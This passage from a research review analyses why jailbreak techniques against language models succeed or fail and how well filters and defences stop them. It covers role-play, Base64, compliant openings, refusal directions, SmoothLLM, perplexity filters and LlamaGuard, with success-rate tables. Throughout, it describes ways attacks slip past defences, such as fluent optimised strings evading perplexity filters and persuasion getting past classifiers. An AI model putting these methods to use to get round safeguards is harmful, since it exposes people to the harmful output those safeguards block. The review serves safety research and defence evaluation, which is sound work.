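Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Word Form Matters*, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They shuffled the letters of a long word in ordinary passages, keeping the first and last in place, so that "relationship" became "relatinioshp". Then they compared the list of numbers that represents the shuffled word inside the model with the list for the correct word. Their similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. At the input, the lists were unrelated. By the last layer, the score was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters had moved, but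 only about 0.5 when all of them had. In the largest model, the score for badly shuffled words fell again in the later layers, perhaps because the model processed them as different words.

Blanking out the rest of the passage made little difference, so the models recovered the word mainly from its letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) helps explain why this works. Few English words can be turned into another word by rearranging their inner letters, and those that can, such as "form" and "from", usually differ enough in meaning that context shows which one is meant.

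If this is why refusals survive typos, light misspelling should leave the success rate near the baseline. Latif and colleagues found this on three recent commercial models, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt got similar results much earlier, in *Jailbroken* (2023). *Jailbroken* tested 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, in about thirty forms, with the answers judged by hand. The table gives the percentage of requests that got an on-topic harmful answer under ten of these forms. Each request accounts for about three percentage points.

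| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request (baseline) | 3 | 0 |
| Symbols in place of letters | 9 | 0 |
| Vowels removed | 16 | 6 |
| Most effective public role-play prompt | 75 | 0 |
| Answer must begin with a compliant phrase | 22 | 0 |
| Answer must begin with a greeting | 6 | 0 |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25 | 16 |
| The same rules reversed | 0 | 0 |
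| Base64 encoding, request and answer | 34 | 38 |
| Base64 encoding, request only | 9 | 0 |

Replacing letters with symbols succeeded on two more requests than the baseline on GPT-4 and on no additional requests on Claude. Removing the vowels did slightly better on both models.

Typos fail because the model can recover the intended words, but this doesn't explain why role-play worked on GPT-4, since a role-play leaves the request correctly spelled. Recovery is also imperfect, which may be why Best-of-N succeeds with enough altered copies.

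### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attribute the success of role-play to competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these objectives conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or writing a very improbable continuation. In a role-play, for instance, the model would have to break character to refuse.

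If the conflict matters, removing it should weaken an attack even when the rest of the prompt stays the same. Two pairs of rows in the table test this. Telling GPT-4 to begin with a compliant phrase worked on 22% of requests, while telling it to begin with a neutral greeting worked on 6%. Rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals worked on 25%, while reversed rules, which invited the model to apologise and add warnings, never worked. Because the researchers changed one part of the prompt and measured the effect, these experiments provide evidence about cause. However, they are small, and the reversed rules may have encouraged refusal as well as removing the pressure against it.

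The code attack that Liang and colleagues tested on GPT-4o also lost most of its success without the wording that discouraged refusal.

Making models larger won't necessarily resolve the conflict. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt point out that OpenAI rewarded InstructGPT, an earlier model, for good answers but also penalised it for moving too far from the original text predictor. This kind of training balances safety against the habit of continuing text, so some prompts can tip the balance towards continuing text.

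Developers can still train against a particular conflict. Every role-play prompt failed on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. The model also refused a harmless request inside these prompts, so it had learned to refuse the role-play template itself as well as harmful requests.

Neither a misspelled request nor a plain paraphrase creates this kind of conflict, so the explanation predicts that both should stay near the baseline, and they usually do. But almost any successful setting can look like a conflict in hindsight, which weakens the explanation. A convincing test has to identify the competing task in advance and vary it.

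### Mismatched generalisation

A model learns to understand text from far larger and more varied data than developers use for refusal training. It can therefore follow some requests that its refusal training doesn't carry over to. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call this mismatched generalisation. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read it and gave unclear responses to 91% of the encoded requests. GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to 34%. Cipher attacks likewise require a model capable enough to read the cipher.

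The table also shows that the attack rarely worked when the request was in Base64 but the answer was in plain text. It succeeded on three of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt suggest that the part of the answer already written affects whether the model goes on to refuse. If so, the encoded answer has a similar effect to the compliant opening phrase, and the attack also uses competing objectives.

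Refusal training probably includes misspelled requests, because people misspell words all the time, and a model that recovers the words doesn't need many examples. Ciphers and invented document formats are much rarer, so the training is more likely to miss them. But outsiders can seldom inspect a company's refusal training. When an attack works, they usually infer that the training missed that form of text, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

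Attacks that combine several changes offer a partial test, because refusal training is less likely to have covered the combination. On this basis, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's 2023 results support this only for Claude. Their attack combined Base64 with the compliant opening and the rules against refusal wording. If the three worked independently and an attacker tried each separately, at least one should succeed on about 62% of requests to GPT-4 and 47% to Claude. The combination succeeded on 56% and 66%, respectively, which on Claude was about six more requests than expected from separate tries.

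#### The part played by chance

Gaps in refusal training can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same training data break on different prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three models trained on each of 25 collections of text. The three models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. The team then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts twenty times on each of the resulting 150 models, which had a billion parameters each, and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

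| What the two models share | Correlation between their results |
|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the initial training on the same text changed which prompts worked much more than repeating the safety training did. Changing the text as well made little further difference. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same initial training run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text.

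The broad categories are still meaningful despite these results. A correlation of about 0.8 is high, and all the models tended to refuse the plainest requests but not those in the strongest templates. The choice of text also greatly affected how often a model failed. But a particular prompt may have worked on a particular model only by chance, even if its success seems to have an explanation. The models were small, and the study measured refusals rather than harmful answers, so the role of chance in the largest commercial models is unknown.

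### Words that trigger refusal

Some refusals depend on a single word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took refused requests that were harmless but sounded dangerous, and replaced the word in each that contributed most to the refusal with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same requests changed the rate by at most 2 points.

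By contrast, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points when the researchers added an unrelated harmful word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, refusals rose by 19 to 33 points even on prompts where the model could reliably name the added word when asked in a new chat.

Misspelling the word that triggers a refusal usually doesn't prevent the refusal, whether the misspelling is deliberate or comes from random noise. The most likely reason is that the word affects refusal only after the model has worked out what it is. Zhang and colleagues traced this process in Qwen3.5-4B. At the harmful word, the model's internal state mostly reflected which word it was and barely predicted refusal. Just before the answer began, different harmful words had all shifted the state in a similar direction, and the shift predicted refusal much better. The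 later layers produced most of this shift.

In the Llama experiments, a lightly scrambled word had regained nearly all its usual representation by the last layer. If the same happens in Qwen, a misspelled harmful word should produce about the same shift towards refusal as the correctly spelled word. A synonym with no harmful associations doesn't produce that shift. This explanation is an inference from two studies that used different models, and the scrambled words were ordinary ones. A direct test would misspell only the word that triggers the refusal, then check both the internal shift and whether the model can still name the word.

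An attacker might gain little even by hiding the sensitive word completely. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most sensitive word in harmful requests, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, but the measured harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04. For about a quarter of the requests, they found no synonym that kept the meaning without the harmful association. Misspelling such a word badly enough to hide it from the model would also keep the model from understanding what the user wants.

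On Qwen3.5-4B, adding a word for a literary style, such as "poetic" or "whimsical", lowered refusals of harmful prompts by about 19 points compared with neutral words of the same length. The researchers had expected words that suggested fiction, education or professional use to lower refusals, but these made no clear difference. A single word is much weaker than a full scenario, so this doesn't show that fictional settings are useless. The result does suggest that a change of style can affect refusal without any stated justification.

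### Can a model register harm and still comply?

To find out how a model represents refusal, researchers record its internal state for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, then subtract the averages:

refusal direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

The result is a list of numbers, called a direction, that describes how the two kinds of state differ. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that erasing the part of the model's state along this direction made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Because they changed the state and the behavior followed, these results are evidence that the direction helps cause refusal.

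A single direction is probably too simple an explanation of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found families of directions able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request is unsafe or because it is unclear. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless requests.

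The subtraction also doesn't show whether the difference between the averages reflects harm, refusal or both, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares refused prompts with answered ones instead. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by taking a harmfulness direction from the model's state at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction from its state at the tokens that follow, just before the answer.

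Zhao and colleagues found that pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing how it internally classed the instruction. They also found cases in which a model refused something it had internally classed as harmless. In some jailbreaks, the model complies even though the internal sign of harm remains.

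*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions for three kinds of successful jailbreak, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and found similar results on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how strongly each direction was present before the answer began.

| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | Low | High |
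| Code-completion task | Low | Low |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

The persona result fits competing objectives, since the model detected the harm but didn't refuse. The code result fits mismatched generalisation, because the model's state was much like its state for a harmless request. The rewritten prompts are harder to explain because they succeeded as jailbreaks despite a high refusal signal. A strong signal at this point evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

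The harm signal came back once the models began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the response, the persona and rewritten prompts looked like ordinary harmful ones, and the code prompts lay between harmful and harmless. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal returns too late to change the answer.

These measurements are all correlations. To test whether the link matters, Chua and colleagues retrained both models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions would appear together on harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell to less than a quarter of its original level. The retraining also included direct examples of refusals, though, so the coupling may not explain the whole drop. None of the three attacks used typos, but if models can understand misspelled requests, harmful ones should score high on both directions.

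### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for something different jailbreaks have in common. For each type of jailbreak, they subtracted the model's average state for plain requests from its average state for the same requests with the jailbreak. They then removed this "jailbreak vector" from the model's state while it answered jailbreak prompts that had previously worked. They used four older models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

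Removing a vector derived from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too. Whichever vector was removed, the average success rate on these prompts fell from 100% to under 14%. Removing a random vector of the same size left it between 57% and 71%, and occasionally led to answers that no longer addressed the question. Removing the vector derived from optimised strings, which look like gibberish, stopped role-play and other readable jailbreaks on the three models where this was tested. Adding a jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests made 27% to 93% of them succeed, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

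The vectors clearly affect refusal, but this doesn't prove that every jailbreak works in the same way. If role-play makes refusal less likely and code hides the harm, a vector that restores refusal could still stop both. The test also provides little evidence about typos. Ball and colleagues tried 25 types of jailbreak, including requests with missing vowels or with symbols in place of letters, but those requests didn't work well enough to be included. The team also left out Base64 and another common encoding.

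Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks succeed by making a request look less harmful to the model. Successful prompts reduced the harm signal on most of the models, but the size of the reduction didn't predict success. The largest reductions tended to come from prompts that hid the request among unrelated tasks, such as writing poems. The version with poems worked on only 33% of requests on Vicuna 13B, while a villain persona worked on 97% on Qwen1.5 14B with a much smaller reduction. Ball and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Their main harm signal may also partly measure refusal, because they took it from the end of the request, where other researchers find the decision to refuse.

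Xu and colleagues compared successful and failed prompts from the same attack, layer by layer. The two groups diverged sharply in the last layers for random noise, repeated rewriting and the cipher, but gradually from the middle layers onwards for translation and ready-made templates. The late divergence can't explain why noise succeeds less often, because rewriting and the cipher show it too.

The difference between the model's last-layer states for successful and failed prompts may not reveal a cause. Those layers prepare the first words of the answer, which differ when an attack succeeds, so the states should differ there however the attack works. The jailbreaks also formed a group separate from harmless prompts in the late layers, which could help someone detect them but doesn't show why they succeed.

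### Paraphrase, verse and ciphers as tests

A good explanation should account for the failure of plain paraphrase, the success of verse on most models, and the mixed results of ciphers.

| Explanation | Plain paraphrase | Verse | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models recover the original request | Fits | Doesn't explain the success | Explains failures only where the model decodes and refuses |
| Competing objectives | Fits | Fits weakly | Fits when the prompt adds a role, examples or an encoded answer |
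| Mismatched generalisation | Fits if refusal training carries over to ordinary rewording | Fits | Fits for models that can decode |
| Particular words | Fits for harmful answers, less well for refusals | Fits in part | Uncertain |

Fewer refusals don't always come with more harmful answers, as Zhou and colleagues found with indirect questions. Similarly, replacing single words noticeably reduced refusals but hardly increased harmful answers. Paraphrase may therefore be less of a problem than it seems for the explanation that refusals depend on sensitive words, even though a paraphrase can replace those words.

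A model that gives a relevant harmful answer to a poem must have understood it, so recovering the request can't be what protects a model from verse. Competing objectives explain the effect only loosely, since the poems offer no justification and the output requested in their closing instructions is much the same as in the prose. The loss of direct words probably helps the attack, but changing one word at a time raised harmfulness far too little to suggest that this loss could produce the whole effect. Mismatched generalisation fits better, and it also allows for the small effect on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Their refusal training may extend further, although nobody outside the companies can check that.

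A model that can read a cipher won't necessarily answer harmful requests written in it. Claude 2 could read an encoding and still gave no harmful answers, and GPT-4 gave very few once Yuan and colleagues made the examples in the prompt harmless. The Base64 results also depended on the rest of the prompt. Refusal training may not extend to requests in cipher, but in these tests the models gave many harmful answers only when something else also pushed them to comply.

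Mismatched generalisation is therefore the only one of the four explanations that can fit all three cases by itself, partly because it is so flexible. Combined with competing objectives, it also explains why a cipher works better with a role than without one. All four explanations predict that ordinary typos should work poorly, because the model recovers the request, misspellings are common in its training data, the sensitive words regain their meaning, and nothing in the prompt competes with refusing. A new setting changes at least one of these conditions, and often several.

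## Which attacks filters and other defences catch

Besides refusal training, developers can screen the prompt, alter it before the model reads it, check the answer, or retrain the model against jailbreaks. Several of the best-known defences date from 2023, when optimised strings were a new attack, and they target text that is improbable or that stops working when slightly changed. They stop most optimised strings but are much less effective against attacks that use stories, roles or arguments.

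### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is, and blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. For a prompt of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all t tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. At a perplexity of 1,000, the typical token has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

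Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 attack prompts with the GCG search. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure each prompt's perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200, excluding those that still ended in the row of exclamation marks from which the search starts. The search chooses tokens for their effect on the target model's answer, whether or not they fit the tokens before them, so another model usually assigns the result a very low probability.

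A fluent story has low perplexity because each word is easy to predict from the words before it. After "the baker took the loaf out of the", the word "oven" is easy to predict, even if the story goes on to ask for something harmful. Alon and Kamfonas found that 79 jailbreaks written by people had similar perplexity to ordinary text. They also trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length. In testing, it caught 355 of 359 candidate prompts from the GCG search but none of 23 human-written jailbreaks. They had not checked whether the GCG prompts succeeded against a model.

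Typos can trigger the filter too. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, while "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would therefore block the second sentence because of one extra letter. Alon and Kamfonas also saw high perplexity for short phrases, code, mathematics and languages other than English, and some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

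Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured how often a perplexity filter flags harmless instructions, using five models with six or seven billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. The filter caught essentially every GCG prompt, but it also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions on average. They considered it too strict to reject prompts by itself, though it could select prompts for a further check.

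A long request can hide a strange string from this filter, because the formula averages over the whole prompt. Suppose a 20-token string has a perplexity of 30,000 and the request before it has a perplexity of 20. The whole prompt scores about 1,300 if the request is 15 tokens long, but only about 68 if it is 100 tokens long. Jain and colleagues therefore also scored the prompt in windows of ten tokens and flagged it if any window was too improbable. This caught every GCG prompt but also flagged 8.9% of the harmless instructions.

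The threshold of 1,000 is meaningful only for the model that calculates the score. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a much simpler model, which predicts each token from the one before it, and needs a threshold of 38,276 to let 99.9% of natural text through.

Attackers have since learned to make optimised strings more fluent. When Jain and colleagues added a low-perplexity goal to the search, the attack became about as ineffective as the plain request before its strings could reliably pass the windowed filter, although shorter strings did somewhat better. About six months later, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) described adapted strings with lower perplexity than natural prompts. The strings in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's,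 and a filter with a threshold of 1,000 missed them.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, detect fluent strings by a different sign, a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty about each next token. Their detector adds up the increases in uncertainty. An isolated jump soon cancels out, but a lasting rise after the string starts triggers an alarm. A story that causes no such rise would probably pass.

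Google found the same divide when it tested defences against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

### SmoothLLM

Most optimised strings stop working when a small share of their characters is changed. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed a tenth of the characters, about ten per string, in GCG strings that had succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. For some kinds of edit, the success rate fell below 1%. They measured success by keyword matching, which usually overstates it, so a judging error is unlikely to explain the drop.

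SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt, typically ten.
2. It randomly changes a small share of the characters in each copy. The edits can fall anywhere, since the defender doesn't know whether the prompt contains a string or where it is.
3. The target model answers every copy.
4. A judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the majority decides.
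5. The user gets one of the answers from the winning side, chosen at random.

The mathematical guarantee has a condition. Robey and colleagues call a string k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With N copies, the probability that the defence succeeds is

Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

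where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, ten copies stop the attack 99.4% of the time. If α is 0.2, they stop it only 3.3% of the time, which is worse than answering a single altered copy. The vote strengthens whichever result is more common.

A framing attack doesn't meet the condition, because no small number of edits reliably destroys it. If SmoothLLM changes "apprentice" to "apprentkce" in the story about banana bread, the model still reads a story in which a baker explains a recipe. α therefore stays close to the chance that the model would refuse the unedited story.

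Robey and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on four models from 2023. The table gives the average success rates, in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string (GCG) | 23.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Repeated revision by another model | 53 | 35.75 | 21.25 |

SmoothLLM cut the success of reworded prompts by 60%, more than would be expected from the argument about stories. One possible reason is that a search for a working prompt stops at the first success, which may be partly luck. SmoothLLM takes a vote over ten new answers, which would remove many lucky successes even if its edits to the prompt did nothing.

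The defence requires the model to answer every copy of the prompt, and the edits can also make harmless prompts harder to answer correctly. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence used twenty copies with 5% of characters altered. Robey and colleagues reduced this kind of loss with a variant that answers the original prompt if the vote classifies it as safe. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the character edits with paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites, which are meant to disrupt the attack while preserving the prompt's meaning.

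### The August 2026 audit

A framing attack, however, works through its meaning. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreaks, including role-play, hypothetical scenarios and rephrased requests, from more than forty public sources and did not adapt them to the defences. A version of the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled the answers, and three people checked some of the labels.

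Besides SmoothLLM, Semantic Smoothing and a perplexity filter, the audit covered two defences against single-prompt attacks. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of a prompt and runs a filter on what remains. Self-Denoised Smoothing blanks out 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several such copies. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | Semantic | Perplexity |
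|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

Four models refused every single-turn prompt without any defence, so all the successful attacks in the undefended average were on Phi-4 and Granite. The prompts were public, and developers may have trained the other four models to refuse them. On those four, the audit could show harm from a defence but no benefit.

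The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records (100 prompts on six models at five thresholds). The mean attack success rate still fell from 13.33% to 11.53%, and Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11%. A filter that flags nothing leaves every prompt unchanged, so something else must have differed between the runs.

DeepSeek's 1.2% is six successes in 500 records. If the researchers had used one answer and one label per prompt at all five thresholds, the number of successes would be a multiple of five, so either the answers or the labels must have changed between thresholds. Pratap and colleagues also mention 803 records that went through a separate token-ratio check, but they don't explain its effect. If that check blocked some prompts, it could account for part of the fall on Phi-4, but not for the rise from 0% to 5% on Gemma.

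This matters for the audit's most striking result, the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random edits disturb the surface features that a weak refusal depends on. The vote could also have contributed by turning prompts that usually worked into prompts that almost always worked. But Phi-4's rate changed by 13 points under a filter that detected nothing, nearly as much as the 14 points under SmoothLLM. The reported p-value of about 0.03 is also for one of thirty comparisons and was not corrected for the others. The audit gives good reason to doubt that SmoothLLM stops framing attacks, but only weak evidence that it makes them more successful.

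The average attack success rate under Erase-and-Check was 13.16% whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which fits the idea that these attacks have no removable part. Self-Denoised Smoothing produced the largest improvement in the table, halving the attack success rate on Granite, perhaps because its blanks removed some of the role-play, but the rate on Phi-4 rose. Semantic Smoothing, which was designed around meaning, had the highest average attack success rate.

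The sixth defence monitors a conversation and raises an alarm if signs of harm build up. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 four-turn conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. The attack succeeded in 42.1% of them. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the failed ones. There was no run without the monitor, so we can't tell whether it prevented any harm.

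### A safety classifier against thirteen attacks

The audit contains no typos or optimised strings, so it can't compare the two kinds of attack under the same defence. Xu and colleagues can, because they tested five defences against their thirteen attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the share of successful attacks that each defence removed:

defence success rate = (ASR without the defence − ASR with it) / ASR without it

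The table gives this rate as a percentage for three of the defences. In this test, LlamaGuard screened the prompts. Hidden State Guard also screens prompts, but its classifier reads a language model's internal state rather than the text. CircuitBreaker retrains the target model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers.

| Attack | LlamaGuard, Mistral | LlamaGuard, Llama | Hidden State Guard, Mistral | Hidden State Guard, Llama | CircuitBreaker, Mistral | CircuitBreaker, Llama |
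|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with optimised string | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Random noise | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| Reversed text | 96 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 71 | 77 |
| Cipher | 90 | 22 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Translation | 87 | 72 | 20 | 49 | 86 | 78 |
| Ready-made templates | 98 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 87 |
| Code completion | 96 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 29 |
| Request split into parts | 56 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 97 |
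| Nested rewriting | 59 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 69 | 61 |
| Persuasion | 33 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Library of learned strategies | 31 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 83 | 90 |
| Repeated revision | 25 | 0 | 96 | 97 | 47 | 76 |
| Several turns | 21 | 52 | 32 | 46 | 63 | 24 |

On Mistral, LlamaGuard blocked 98% of the successful random-noise attacks and 33% of the successful persuasion attacks. In the main comparison, noise had worked on 23% of requests to Mistral and persuasion on 60%. If LlamaGuard blocked the same shares of those successes, noise would still work on about 0.5% of requests and persuasion on about 40%. Persuasion would then succeed about eighty times as often as noise, up from less than three times. Another table in the study gives noise a 46% success rate on Mistral, which LlamaGuard would reduce to about 1%.

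LlamaGuard also blocked nearly all the otherwise successful attacks that used ready-made templates or code, though these are not altered-character attacks. It did worst against prompts that another model had newly written or revised in ordinary language. A fixed template changes little between uses and usually leaves the harmful request intact, so a classifier has something to recognise, but a persuasive rewrite may share few words with the original request.

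Not every attack that alters the surface of the text is easy to filter. LlamaGuard stopped only 22% of the cipher attacks that had succeeded on Llama, which fits the experts' choice of ciphers against deployed safeguards. Some of the other percentages for Llama are based on few cases. Noise, for example, had worked on only 22 of 200 requests, so each of those 22 changes the percentage by about 4.5 points.

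Altered characters can mislead small filter models, so a misspelled request that the target model reads correctly may get past its filter.

### Defences that cover both kinds

Hidden State Guard prevented at least 96% of the successful attempts from eleven attacks on both models, including noise, ciphers, code and persuasion. It was less effective against translation and conversations over several turns. CircuitBreaker also made every attack less successful, but the effect varied by attack. On Llama, it prevented 91% of the successful attempts that used noise but only 29% of those that used code completion.

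Xu and colleagues also tested two simpler defences. SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It cut successful persuasion attacks by 94% on Llama but by 1% on Mistral, so its effect depended heavily on how well the model already refused. Aligner uses a second model to rewrite the answer. The defences also added overhead.

| Defence | Extra tokens | Extra memory (GB) | Extra time (seconds) |
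|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitBreaker | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| SelfReminder | 87 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| LlamaGuard | 636 | 15.3 | 0.8 |
| Aligner | 2,279 | 5.9 | 29.7 |

CircuitBreaker takes the least compute to run, but a developer has to retrain each model to use it, and the retraining slightly reduced accuracy. Hidden State Guard and LlamaGuard caused little or no loss on ordinary tasks. Aligner sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

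Those ordinary tasks were mostly mathematics and logic, with some questions about American football, so they are a poor test of whether a defence refuses harmless prompts that look suspicious. Because jailbreaks form their own group in a model's late layers, a detector could learn to recognise how jailbreaks are written instead of the harm in them. It might then block a novelist's request about a villain or a harmless program with missing lines. A better test would give the detector innocent requests in the same stories, forms and ciphers as the attacks. Xu and colleagues also call for tests against attackers who know that a defence reads internal states and adapt to it.

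Checking the model's answer avoids some of these problems, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, three string attacks succeeded on 54% to 77% of requests across thirteen models. When Llama Guard 3 checked the answers, the rates fell to between 6% and 18%, and the filter worked even on the fluent strings that perplexity had missed. Checking answers should also help against stories and persuasion, but that experiment didn't include them. An answer filter can make the same mistakes as a judge, such as missing instructions in a character's dialogue or in a cipher.
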